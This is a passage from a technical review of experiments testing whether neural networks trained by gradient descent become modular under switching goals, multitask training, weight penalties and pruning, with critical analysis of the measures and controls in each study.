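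To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other, and compared the network's activities before and after. With v and w as the two lists of activities, the score was

|v − w| / √(|v| · |w|),

where |v| is the length of v as a vector. A low score means that replacing one digit disturbs the network little. The average was about 0.68 for the control networks, over four runs, and about 0.55 for those with changing goals, over roughly as many. The spread was about 0.02 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Once or twice, a network with changing goals failed to learn anything and dropped out of the comparison.

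A fall of about a fifth is larger than the spread between runs, so changing the goals probably had an effect. It doesn't establish that the networks became modular, and the experimenter also distrusted the measure. A change of 2 in one unit gives the same distance as a change of 1 in each of four units, so the score cannot be used to distinguish a concentrated disturbance from a diffuse one. Units that are strongly active on every image also lower the score, because they add to |v| and |w| without adding to the difference.

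The control group is also a weakness. It was trained on x + y, which treats both digits alike, whereas 3x − 5y does not. A network trained on 3x − 5y throughout might also have scored lower. The team itself proposed comparing changing values of a and b with fixed ones. The targets also ran up to 144 with changing goals but only to 18 in the control group, and larger targets produce larger errors and therefore larger gradient steps.

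Even a well-controlled version might not produce separate modules. If the two units before the output hold x and y, the network can meet each new goal by changing two output weights. But it can do so just as easily if the units hold x + y and x − y, because

ax + by = ((a + b)/2) · (x + y) + ((a − b)/2) · (x − y).

Random goals penalize a network that keeps only the sum of x and y. They don't favor keeping x and y in separate units over keeping two mixtures of them, so separating them would require some other pressure, such as a connection cost. No larger experiment with randomly sampled MVG seems to have followed, including in 2025 and 2026.

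### Image classifiers with changing labels

In 2020, Lu Chen and Masayuki Murata applied goal switching to networks of a more realistic size in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*. They wanted to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each goal was a yes-or-no question, such as "is this an airplane?" or "is this a ship?". The images and the two output units stayed the same, and only the correct answers changed, so the network had no cue about which goal was current.

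These goals are modular only in a loose sense. Recognising airplanes and recognising ships both rely on edges and curves, but the goals are not different combinations of a defined set of subtasks. Chen and Murata acknowledged this and gave their method a different name from MVG.

They switched among 2 to 10 goals every 1 to 100 epochs, without adding a connection cost. Networks that had alternated between airplanes and ships returned to 96.5 per cent training accuracy on airplanes within a few epochs, much faster than a network trained only on ships. But the ship network had never learned airplanes, so the comparison mixes memory of an old skill with the benefit of having practised it at all. With many goals, the advantage depended on frequent switching. When the goal changed only every 100 epochs, training on more than six goals slowed relearning.

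The evidence about structure is indirect. Chen and Murata treated each channel of the network as a point, removed the weaker links, and counted small wiring patterns. These included the bifan, in which two units connect to the same two units in the next layer, and the diamond, in which one unit connects to two others that both connect to a fourth. Kashtan and Alon had found that these patterns became common under MVG. The trained networks had more of these patterns than random networks did, and the excess was larger after goal switching than after training on one goal.

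This does not establish that there are modules. A pair of fully connected layers contains every possible bifan but has no modules. If training leaves most of the strong links among a few busy channels, the number of bifans also rises, but the result is one dense block and some idle channels.

In a follow-up study, *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chen and Murata (2020) switched the goal between airplanes and trucks every epoch for 600 epochs. This time they also multiplied every convolutional weight by 0.99 at each switch, which acts as a connection cost. To measure modularity directly, they built a graph of 195 channels, with the variance of each filter's weights as the link strength, and searched for the division with the highest modularity score, Q.

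| Training in the follow-up study | Q score |
|---|---|
| None (average of 10 random networks) | 0.1424 |
| Airplanes only | 0.1865 |
| Trucks for 100 epochs, then airplanes for 600 | 0.1933 |
| Airplanes only, with shrinking weights | 0.1995 |
| Airplanes and trucks alternating, with shrinking weights | 0.2041 |
| Airplanes only, at a lower learning rate | 0.2339 |

Most of the difference in Q between the fixed-goal network and the one with both pressures comes from shrinking the weights, which raised Q by 0.0130. Goal switching added 0.0046. Each score for a trained network comes from a single run, and 0.0046 is smaller than the difference between the networks in the second and third rows, which had neither repeated switching nor shrinking weights.

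The last row casts more doubt on the effect of goal switching. For a later part of the same study, Chen and Murata lowered the learning rate from 0.07 to 0.01, and the ordinary fixed-goal network's Q rose to 0.2339. That is higher than the Q of the network with both pressures, and the rise is about ten times the apparent effect of goal switching. The learning rate has no obvious link to modularity, yet it can change Q more than goal switching appears to. The main comparison also used different learning rates, 0.1 for switching and 0.07 for the fixed goal, which may account for the difference in Q.

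Two other results are more favourable. Alternating between birds and a second class, with shrinking weights, gave a Q of 0.2203, against 0.1856 for birds alone. This is a much larger gap, but there is no figure for shrinking weights alone. Q also tended to rise as the number of goals increased from two to eight. All of those networks had shrinking weights, so shrinking weights alone cannot easily explain the trend. The variety of goals might, and separating its effect from that of switching would require a control group trained on all the goals at once.

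Networks with changing goals also learned new classes faster. For example, after training on airplanes and trucks, the network learned to recognise cats sooner than a network trained only on airplanes, and sooner than one with shrinking weights and a fixed goal. Chen and Murata also built a network that was modular by design, by repeatedly finding its clusters and shrinking the weights between them. Its Q was 0.5506, far above that of any network with changing goals, but it learned new classes more slowly than those networks. Although the learning rates differed here too, training on several goals looks like a better explanation of fast learning than a high Q.

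Goal switching also did not speed up training on the original goals. In the evolution studies, populations reached a goal in fewer generations when the goal kept changing, and Kashtan and colleagues report that the speedup was larger for harder goals. The image classifiers, however, ended with lower accuracy under changing goals than under a fixed one, and accuracy fell further as more goals were added.

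In *2021 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, Chen described the networks from this project as highly modular and said the method had also been used in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The image classifiers' scores in the table don't seem to support the word "highly".

### Gates that learn faster than the weights

More recent work on changing tasks mostly omits part of the original design. In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026), training alternates between two tasks, but the network starts with modules and each task has its own output units. The networks in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* also have separate outputs for each task, and they train on all tasks jointly.

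Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, kept the hidden switch. Their networks trained on one task for a while (a block), then on another, and so on, with no signal of the current task or of when it changed. Each task was to reproduce the output of a fixed random matrix. The network had several matrices of its own, W₁, W₂ and so on, and each had a gate, a single number that scales its contribution:

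y = c₁ · W₁x + c₂ · W₂x + …

Gradient descent adjusted both the matrices and the gates, but in the main experiment the gates learned more than 40 times as fast as ordinary weights. Unlike ordinary weights, the gates also had a penalty that kept them from going negative and kept their total size close to 1. The penalty does not itself favour specialization, because two gates at ½ satisfy it just as well as one at 1 and the other at 0.

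In the first few blocks, both matrices moved towards the current task and lost what they had learned before. Later, each matrix settled on one task. From then on, the network changed mainly its gates after a switch, and it recovered faster as training went on. With equal learning speeds and no penalty on the gates, the network kept overwriting what it had learned and relearning it.

A reduced version of the model shows why. Represent the correct output as (1, 0) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2, and each matrix by a pair of numbers for how much of each task it contains. The updates are

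- change in matrix p: proportional to c_p · e
- change in gate p: proportional to w_p · e, plus the effect of the penalty

where e is the correct output minus the actual output. Suppose that matrix 1 has specialized in task 1, so w₁ = (1, 0), and matrix 2 in task 2, so w₂ = (0, 1). During task 1 the gates are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. When task 2 begins, the error is (−1, 1). The slope for gate 1 is then −1 and the slope for gate 2 is +1, so the first closes and the second opens. Matrix 2 does not change at first because its gate is closed. Matrix 1 does start to change, and it keeps most of its knowledge only if its gate closes quickly.

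If the matrices have not specialized, the gates cannot help. With w₁ and w₂ both equal to (1, 0) and both gates at ½, the error is again (−1, 1), but the slopes for the two gates are identical, and the two matrices receive identical updates. Small initial differences have to grow before the gates become useful, and they do grow because a matrix with a more open gate learns more of the current task, and a matrix that fits the current task better gets a more open gate.

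Sandbrink and colleagues also solved for how much a specialized network loses during a switch. In a symmetric case with two tasks,

s = √(1 − ½ · (τ_c/τ_w) · (1 − g²)),

where s is the degree of specialization, g is the difference between the gates, and τ_c and τ_w are the time scales of the gates and the matrices (a smaller number means faster learning). Halfway through the switch, when g = 0, specialization falls to about 0.71 if the two learn equally fast, but only to about 0.97 if the gates are ten times as fast.

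Longer blocks increased specialization, even when the total amount of training stayed the same. If the tasks alternate very quickly, gradient descent in effect trains on their average. Without a cue, the network's best output is the average of the two correct answers, and nothing separates the matrices. In Kashtan and colleagues' two-by-two example, fast switching worked because one matrix met both goals. Fast switching can therefore help or hinder modularity, depending on whether the goals have a common solution. AND and OR have none, so an experiment on them should include long intervals between switches.

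Specialization is less surprising in the gated design, which has ready-made compartments, than in an ordinary network. But Sandbrink and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fully connected two-layer linear network. When the second layer learned faster and had a similar penalty, the units of the first layer formed groups by task, and the second layer acted as the gates. The second layer did not act this way without the penalty. Standard training usually has one learning rate for all layers and no such penalty, so these results do not imply that goal switching would have this effect by default. The difference in learning speed may sometimes arise anyway, since the gates naturally adapt faster when the tasks have many dimensions.

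A weight cost also mattered in one variant. With four gated matrices and only two tasks, the network spread each task over several matrices. Adding an L2 penalty shrank the spare matrices until only one per task remained.

As a proof of concept in a nonlinear network, the researchers put a gated layer on top of a convolutional network already trained to classify MNIST digits. The task alternated between the normal labels and a scrambled set, in which a 7, for example, was labelled 8. After the first few switches, the gated network recovered its accuracy quickly each time the labels changed, while the version without fast, penalized gates had to relearn them every time.

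This is the clearest demonstration that hidden goal switching can produce specialized parts under gradient descent, but they are not the parts MVG is supposed to produce. In most of these experiments the tasks had nothing in common, and each module handled one entire task. When the researchers made the tasks overlap, as MVG requires, specialization largely survived but slowly weakened. On the retina problem, the same process could produce one module for AND and another for OR, each with its own left and right detectors. Such a network would switch goals quickly and pass a test of whether each goal depends on its own part, but it would have learned both detectors twice.

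## Training one network on several tasks

If a network receives a cue for the current task, or has separate outputs for each task, one set of weights can satisfy every task. The network does not have to relearn anything when the task changes, so the experimenter can mix the tasks during training and the network learns to switch internally. In the retina problem, the cue could be one extra input, set to −1 for "left AND right" and +1 for "left OR right". Connecting this input to the output unit with a weight of 1 has the same effect as changing that unit's bias.

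This removes the main reason to expect modules under MVG, which was that a modular network has fewer weights to change after each switch. Any pressure towards modules has to come from somewhere else, and the usual candidate is interference during training. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two outputs, and more activity in the unit would reduce one output's error but increase the other's. The two gradients partly cancel, so neither output gets the change that would reduce its error. A unit that serves only one output avoids this conflict, but it can't compute something useful to both.

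### What and where

In the classic test of this trade-off, a 1989 vision study, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn trained small networks to report both which pattern was in an image and where it was. Each of nine 3-by-3-pixel patterns could appear in nine positions on a 5-by-5 grid, giving 81 images. As Bullinaria recounts in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2006), they found that networks with separate hidden units for "what" and "where" learned more easily than networks that shared all their hidden units.

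Bullinaria showed that this advantage depends on the loss. Let y be the output of a unit that squeezes its total input a into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid curve, and let t be the correct answer, 0 or 1. The slopes that drive learning are

- squared error, ½(y − t)²: slope (y − t) · y · (1 − y)
- cross-entropy, −t · ln y − (1 − t) · ln(1 − y): slope y − t

Squared error barely corrects an output that is close to the wrong extreme. If the correct answer is 1 and the output is 0.01, the slope of the error with respect to the output unit's input is about −0.0098 under squared error and −0.99 under cross-entropy. Interference between tasks can push outputs to the wrong extreme, and separate modules make this less likely. Cross-entropy corrects such mistakes quickly, so interference does less damage and the flexibility of shared units matters more.

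Bullinaria combined evolution with gradient descent to find the best design. Evolution set how many hidden units served "what", "where" or both, along with the learning rates, the range of the initial weights and the mixture of the two losses. Gradient descent then trained the weights, and the fittest networks were those that learned all 81 images in the fewest epochs. With 36 hidden units, the evolved networks used almost pure cross-entropy, were completely non-modular and learned the task in about 18 epochs. The evolved design was also non-modular with anywhere from 9 hidden units, the minimum for the task, to 1,000.

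Limiting the connections reversed the result. In networks of 72 hidden units, the number of shared units fell almost linearly as Bullinaria reduced the proportion of connections allowed, reaching about zero at half. A shared unit needs connections to both groups of outputs and a dedicated unit to only one, so a limit on connections favors dedicated units.

The best design also depended on the tasks. Bullinaria tried pairs of classification tasks that required networks to sort a stream of new points on a plane. The best network for one pair was non-modular unless connections were scarce, while the best network for another was modular even with full connectivity. Runs that forced the network to be modular or non-modular confirmed that evolution had found the faster design in each case.

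These experiments measure which wiring helps gradient descent learn quickly, but they don't test whether gradient descent would create that wiring, because evolution selected it before training began. Even evolution may not produce modular networks just because they have an advantage. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, found that gradual changes to the connections always led to non-modular networks, although large modular networks were slightly more efficient.

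In a newer version of the what-and-where task, both tasks share a hidden layer, and gradient descent determines whether its units specialize. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a ReLU network on images with a single lit pixel to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine places it occupied within the region. Hidden units specialized in one of the two answers when the loss penalized both activity and weights, but not without those penalties, so having two tasks with separate outputs was not enough to produce specialization. Specialization also depended on the data. It largely disappeared when the researchers left out extreme combinations of "what" and "where" (the corners of the 9-by-9 table of combinations), but survived when they left out the table's diagonal.

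### Clusters for shared steps

The results were more encouraging for recurrent networks. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. All the tasks used the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs, a cue showed which task to perform, and training mixed the tasks at random.

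For each unit, the researchers measured how much its activity varied across the conditions of each task. They then compared pairs of tasks with

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B),

where V_A and V_B are the unit's variances in tasks A and B. A value near 1 or −1 means that the unit works mainly on one of the two tasks. In an example network, the units formed about a dozen clusters, and removing a cluster damaged particular groups of tasks.

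The clusters mostly matched steps that several tasks shared, rather than whole tasks. For instance, two of the tasks required the network to decide based on one kind of stimulus and ignore another, and the cue determined which kind was relevant. One group of units handled the first kind of stimulus, another handled the second, and a third contributed to the decision in both tasks. Removing either specialized group disabled one of these tasks but not the other, while removing the shared group impaired every decision task.

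*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) described this reuse as shared patterns of activity over time. Networks trained on a similar collection of tasks developed one pattern for each subtask, such as holding a memory or reversing a response, and used it in every task that included that subtask. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice instead of reusing it, but the two additions had separate inputs and outputs, whereas the tasks in Driscoll and colleagues' study shared both.

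A network can still separate tasks that make different demands. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) examined 20 networks that had each learned five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely the same directions in the population's activity. The fifth, which presented the options one after another and so required memory, used directions almost at right angles to these.

Yang and colleagues' result also depended heavily on the activation function. They trained 256 networks with different settings and analysed those that learned every task. More than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or softplus units (softplus is a smoothed ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh units, whether or not their output could go negative, had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method allowed. An L1 penalty on the weights made much less difference.

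Saha and colleagues found the same contrast when they returned to these tasks. When two tasks shared no computation, 74 per cent of the units in a softplus network specialized in one task, compared with 30 per cent in a tanh network. Since both networks learned the same tasks, learning several tasks cannot by itself explain the clusters. Independence between parts of a task does not guarantee specialization either. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, a network had to maintain two independent memories, and its units responded to mixtures of both until the researchers added an objective that discouraged shared information.

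The clusters are also evidence only of functional modularity. Yang and colleagues grouped units by their activity, and noted that units in the same cluster could have quite different connections. *Growing Brains* (2023) compared networks trained on the 20 tasks with copies whose hidden units had been shuffled in space, and found that neither ordinary training nor an L1 penalty had produced any spatial grouping. It also reports that a network can solve all 20 tasks with no recurrent connections except those from each unit to itself. The tasks therefore don't require hidden units to communicate with each other, which makes them a poor test of whether training arranges that communication into modules.

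### When a cue splits the hidden layer

A cue can create a need for separate groups of units if it changes how the network should use its other inputs. Suppose the input consists of a feature x and a cue c, each either 1 or −1. When c is 1, the answer should be "yes" if x is 1. When c is −1, the answer should be "yes" if x is −1. No weighted sum of x and c with a single threshold gives the right answer in all four cases, but two hidden ReLU units solve the problem:

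- h₁ = max(0, x + c − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, −x − c − 1)

The unit h₁ is active only when x and c are both 1, and h₂ only when both are −1, so the output unit can add them and output "yes" when the total is above ½. Each hidden unit is active in only one context, but also for only one value of x, so it is just as accurate to say that the network has divided the problem by feature as by context.

Adding a second task removes the ambiguity. Suppose another output must apply the same rule to a feature y. Dividing the cases by x doesn't help with this task, because when x is 1, the answer still depends on the combination of y and c. Dividing them by c helps with both tasks, since each answer depends on a single feature once c is fixed. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) calculated that the number of alternative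 divisions falls rapidly as the number of tasks grows, while dividing by context always works.

The argument depends on x and c being separate inputs. If the input instead has one unit for each of their four combinations, the network doesn't need to divide anything, because the output unit can give positive weights to the two combinations whose correct answer is "yes".

Johnston and Fusi trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs with separate features, inputs with fully mixed features, and blends of the two. Each stimulus typically had three relevant features, four irrelevant ones, and a cue for one of two contexts. In each context, the networks had to perform one or more randomly chosen classifications. With separate features, many hidden units became active in one context and nearly silent in the other, whether the network had one task per context or ten. With fully mixed features,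 no such groups of units formed. These networks showed no modular structure when they had few tasks, but with enough tasks they used separate directions in their activity for the two contexts, spread over the same units.

So the form of the input determined whether units specialized, and the number of tasks affected only the weaker kind of separation. In the latest version of the study, *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) again conclude that specialized groups of units emerge only when the input is low-dimensional, meaning that it varies along few independent directions. In their account, networks can learn from the separate features or from the mixtures, and whichever allows faster learning comes to dominate.

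The starting weights can have a related effect. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that the variance of the initial weights determined how trained networks represented two context-dependent tasks. In what they call lazy learning, random connections to the hidden layer mix the inputs into many combinations, much as Johnston and Fusi's mixed inputs do. The network can then solve the tasks without reorganizing that layer. In rich learning, the hidden units come to emphasize the features that matter. A multitask experiment that tries only one scale of initial weights could therefore miss an effect that occurs at another.

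The modules in Johnston and Fusi's networks correspond to contexts, not to reusable subtasks. The same three features were relevant in both contexts, yet separate units processed them in each. The retina problem with a cue gives no comparable reason to split by context, because the cue only has to shift the bias of the output unit. The network could use the same left and right detectors for both goals, but this does not guarantee that it will keep the two detectors separate.

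### More tasks than the network can hold

Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, found signs that training a small network on more tasks makes it more modular, which is surprising if separate modules use up units that tasks could share. They trained recurrent networks of 64, 32, 25 and 16 units on different numbers of Yang's tasks, with five runs for each combination, and calculated Q from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. Q rose with the number of tasks in the networks with 25 and 16 units, but did not depend on it in the larger networks, which learned the tasks well. Among the 16-unit networks, those trained on only three tasks had clearly lower Q than the rest.

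Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse scarce circuits, but they measured only the weights, so their result doesn't show that the clusters perform reusable steps. The result also appears only where the networks learned poorly. Training on too many tasks may have raised raw Q just by making the weights more uneven in size. Comparing the networks with shuffled copies would show whether it did.

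*Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior* (2022) suggests a different link between capacity and modules. In that study, a narrow hidden layer limited how many output patterns a network could learn, but the limit was less severe when the required outputs themselves fell into modules. Imposing this structure on the outputs also made the learned weights modular. If so, the structure comes from the tasks, and a set of unrelated tasks could overload a network just as badly without making it modular.

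Wu and Gu also tested whether modularity depends on how a network acquires its connections. They started with 84 unconnected recurrent units and added 10 connections every 500 training batches until there were 800, about 11 per cent of all possible connections. The control networks had 800 connections from the start. Over 10 runs per condition, the growing networks were more modular (had higher Q), whether the researchers placed new connections at random, favoured short distances or combined the two rules.

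This effect is separate from the effect of the number of tasks, which appeared in networks that did not grow. It might also result from uneven training time rather than from the tasks. The earliest connections trained for about 40,000 batches and the last for about 500, so weights in the grown networks probably varied more in size than those in the control networks. Growing a network on a single task would show whether multitasking contributes to the increase.

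*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2025), a follow-up study, compared recurrent networks that learned one task, several tasks at once, or several tasks introduced one after another. Learning several tasks increased modularity, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity, and introducing them one after another increased it most. Networks trained incrementally also kept their performance better when the researchers selectively removed connections.

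But Yang and colleagues also taught networks tasks one after another, while protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Most units then took part in both of the cue-dependent decision tasks, whereas mixing the tasks during training had produced specialized groups of units. The protection may have caused the difference, since it limits how far the network can reorganize. The studies also measure different things, one the structure of the network and the other the specialization of its units.

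Modularity can rise during training on a single task, so multitask experiments need single-task controls trained for as long. Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, trained 120 networks on one memory task, which was to report whether the current stimulus matched the one shown five steps earlier. They grouped each network's 120 hidden units by the correlations between their activities. As training progressed, the groups became fewer and more distinct, and accuracy rose with modularity. But among networks at the same late stage of training, the more modular ones tended to be less accurate.

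## Penalties on the number and strength of connections, and pruning

Clune and colleagues got modular networks under a fixed goal by penalizing connections. Machine-learning researchers often add L1 or L2 penalties to the loss so that networks fit less of the noise in their data, and they prune networks to save computation. If connection costs also produce modules under gradient descent, some of these ordinary training methods should already do so.

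### What each method does to a weight

An L2 penalty adds λw² to the loss for each weight w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this term is 2λw, so the penalty shrinks every weight by the same small percentage at each training step. An L1 penalty adds λ|w|, whose slope is λ for a positive weight and −λ for a negative one, so it moves every weight the same distance towards zero at each step.

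Suppose that the rest of the loss is ½(w − a)², which is smallest when w equals some positive number a. With the penalty added, the best value of w becomes

- under L2: w = a / (1 + 2λ)
- under L1: w = a − λ if a is greater than λ, and otherwise w = 0

With λ = 0.2, a useful weight of 1 shrinks to 0.71 under an L2 penalty (λw²) and to 0.8 under an L1 penalty (λ|w|). A marginal weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.07 under L2 but to zero under L1. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* explains this difference by how the penalties behave at zero. The slope of the L1 penalty jumps from −λ to λ there, so a weight stays at zero unless the slope of the task loss is steeper than λ. The slope of the L2 penalty is zero there, so even a very small slope in the task loss gives the weight a nonzero value. In practice, finite training steps make an L1-penalized weight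 jitter around zero, so researchers usually count weights with magnitudes below some threshold as absent.

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, holds them there, and lets training continue with the rest. The usual measure of importance is a weight's absolute value. Unlike the penalties, pruning doesn't shrink the remaining weights, and the researcher has to decide how many to remove and when.

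### Rotating a hidden layer

A small network shows why the choice between L1 and L2 matters for modularity. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, all linear, and it must copy each input to the matching output. In the modular solution, each hidden unit carries one input. Four weights are 1 and the other four are 0, so the sum of squared weights and the sum of absolute weights are both 4.

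Now rotate the hidden layer by an angle θ, so that the hidden units carry

- h₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ
- h₂ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

and let the output weights rotate the signals back. The network still computes the same function. The sum of squared weights is 4(cos² θ + sin² θ), which is 4 at every angle. The sum of absolute weights is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which rises to 4√2, or about 5.66, at 45 degrees, where both hidden units mix both inputs equally. An L2 penalty therefore has no effect on whether the network separates its signals, while an L1 penalty pushes it back towards the modular solution after even a slight rotation.

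An L1 penalty still isn't equivalent to a penalty on the number of connections. In Kashtan and colleagues' two-by-two example, the mixed matrix and the modular identity matrix both have an L1 penalty of 2, so L1 favors neither. L2 isn't always neutral, because ReLU units cut off negative values, so rotating their signals usually changes what the network computes. Dorrell and colleagues got specialized ReLU units by penalizing both weights and activity.

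### Sparse networks without modules

Removing connections does not by itself create modules. A network in which 50 inputs feed one hidden unit, which feeds 50 outputs, has 100 connections, compared with 2,500 if every input connected directly to every output. But it has no modular structure, because every connection starts or ends at the hidden unit. If all the weights are equal, the best Q score is 0, which comes from putting the whole network in one cluster. Any division that leaves m input or output units outside the hidden unit's cluster has a Q of at most −m(m + 1)/40,000.

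Larger networks can stay mixed without a bottleneck like this. In a network with 256 units per layer, removing 90 per cent of the connections leaves each unit with about 25 links to the next layer. Two steps of 25 links make up to 625 paths, which is enough to reach all 256 units two layers later, so whether pruning separates the network depends on which links remain.

### Clusters in image classifiers

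Filan and colleagues ran the most detailed structural tests under gradient descent. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They trained each network for 20 epochs without pruning, then for 20 more while gradually pruning 90 per cent of the weights. Some networks also had an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or dropout, and others had none of these, with five runs of each kind. Test accuracy was about 98 per cent on digits and 87 to 89 per cent on clothing.

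Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), presents these experiments again. Before training, the networks had an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4 when divided into 12 clusters. After training and pruning, the digit classifiers averaged 8.88 without dropout and 8.35 with it. The lower n-cut means that the networks were more clusterable than before training, and they were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies too.

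Before pruning, the L1 and L2 penalties both raised absolute clusterability but lowered relative clusterability. After pruning, neither penalty raised absolute clusterability, and the pruned L1 networks were the only ones that ended no more clusterable than they had been before training. Dropout, which doesn't penalize connections, raised both absolute and relative clusterability. This may be because dropout produces groups of near-identical units, as Lange and colleagues found.

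Pruned digit classifiers divided into 10 clusters had an average n-cut of 7.14, against 7.40 for their shuffled copies. With dropout, the averages were 6.69 and 7.42. These differences are statistically clear but small. Dividing n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads to other clusters. This share is 74 per cent in the shuffled copies, 71 per cent in the networks trained without dropout, and still 67 per cent in those trained with it. A network can therefore easily pass the test of relative clusterability without having parts that anyone could study separately.

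Filan and colleagues shuffled the nonzero weights of some pruned networks, leaving the zeros in place. The shuffled networks were more clusterable than copies with all their weights shuffled, but less clusterable than the original networks. So both the pattern of connections left by pruning and the strengths of those connections made the networks more clusterable.

### Do the clusters come from subtasks?

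Filan and colleagues built their "halves" datasets to test whether separable subtasks cause clustering. Each picture contains two images squeezed side by side. In the "different" version, the two digits are independent and the network must output their sum modulo 10. One group of units could recognise the left digit and another the right, with no connections needed between the groups until the digits are added. In the "same" version, both images show the same digit and the network must output that digit, so there is less reason to process the halves separately. The researchers made a second pair of datasets from the clothing pictures by assigning a number to each type of clothing.

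Networks trained on the "different" version had higher relative clusterability than those trained on the "same" version, as the researchers expected, but their absolute clusterability was no higher. The "different" version was also harder. Networks trained on it reached about 92 per cent accuracy on digits, against 99 per cent for the "same" version, and 71 to 72 per cent on clothing, against 93 to 94 per cent. N-cut also cannot show whether any cluster handled only the left or only the right image, which is the division we would expect from the subtasks.

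Another test mixed pictures of digits to recognise with pictures of vertical lines to count. If different parts of a network specialised in different kinds of picture, the mixture should have produced clearer clusters than either kind alone. But the mixture's n-cut, 7.96 or 8.26 depending on whether lines and digits shared labels, fell between those for lines (7.36) and digits (8.88).

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on tasks that had either obvious shared parts or no meaningful parts. In the polynomial task, a network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 sums of terms such as x², xy and x²y². Each of the eight terms that varied with the inputs appeared in half of the sums, so a network could compute it once and reuse it. In the other tasks, a network had to match pictures of random noise to random labels.

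| Task, without dropout | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Shuffled copies after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, no penalty | 9.81 | 8.01 | 9.30 |
| Polynomials, L1 | 9.21 | 6.67 | 8.47 |
| Polynomials, L2 | 8.12 | 8.44 | 9.80 |
| Random labels, not learned | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 |
| Random labels, memorized | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 |

The networks in the fourth row were trained on 60,000 random pictures and did no better than guessing. Pruning still lowered their n-cut by almost 1, and the shuffled copies show that sparsity explains all of this drop. In the digit classifiers, n-cut fell by about 1.4 from its value before training, so sparsity alone could account for roughly two thirds of the drop.

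The networks in the last row trained for longer on only 3,000 random pictures, and they memorized every label. All ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. Random labels have no subtasks, so relative clusterability can arise even when the task has no parts for the clusters to match. Filan and colleagues concluded that clustering is a by-product of learning or memorization and does not come from gradient steps alone.

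The L1 polynomial networks had the lowest n-cut in the table, in contrast to the pruned L1 image classifiers. However, they had also learned the task badly, with an average test loss of 0.192, compared with 0.024 for networks without a penalty. The penalty may have simplified the networks partly by stopping them from learning some of the outputs.

Filan writes in the introduction to his dissertation that the results on which datasets produce clustering are ambiguous and that no simple theory predicts them. In the dissertation's functional tests, removing a cluster from an image classifier reduced accuracy more than removing a random group of units, and the units in a cluster were easier to activate together. But clusters did not seem to specialize in particular classes of image, so what they do remains unclear.

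### A reported check with another measure

In a 2022 footnote, the AI Safety Camp team that had failed to reproduce the retina result cast doubt on these findings. The team said it had heard from Filan that he and his colleagues had repeated the work with a different measure of modularity and found no more modularity than chance would produce.

The footnote is second-hand and gives neither the measure nor any numbers. According to the same list, the team had noticed that measures based on connection weights and measures based on derivatives of the units' activity gave very different results, so one could detect significant modularity in a network where the other detected none. The check may have used a derivative-based measure, but the footnote doesn't confirm this.

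Filan's group did not withdraw its results. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) reported that image classifiers, including some large ones, were often highly clusterable. Filan's spring 2024 dissertation repeats the 2021 findings and mentions no such check in its introduction or conclusion. The unpublished check is a reason to doubt that the clustering would appear under a different measure, but it does not refute the measurements themselves.

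Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models "highly unclusterable". This is compatible with the earlier finding that trained networks have clearer clusters than their shuffled copies, because a network can have slightly clearer clusters and still send most of its connection weight across cluster boundaries, as the digit classifiers did. For someone who hopes to study the parts of a network separately, the share of weight that crosses those boundaries is more relevant than the comparison with shuffled copies.

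### L1 penalties and several tasks

A penalty on connections could lead a network to use different weights for different tasks, even if its units don't form clear clusters. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, from October 2026, tests this in networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Each network received two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule had its own seven outputs. The researchers trained 30 networks for each setting of the penalty.

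To find the part of a network used for a rule, they set weights to zero one at a time and measured how much that rule's outputs changed. In each layer, they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any that had almost no effect. They then removed all the other weights at once and tested the remaining network.

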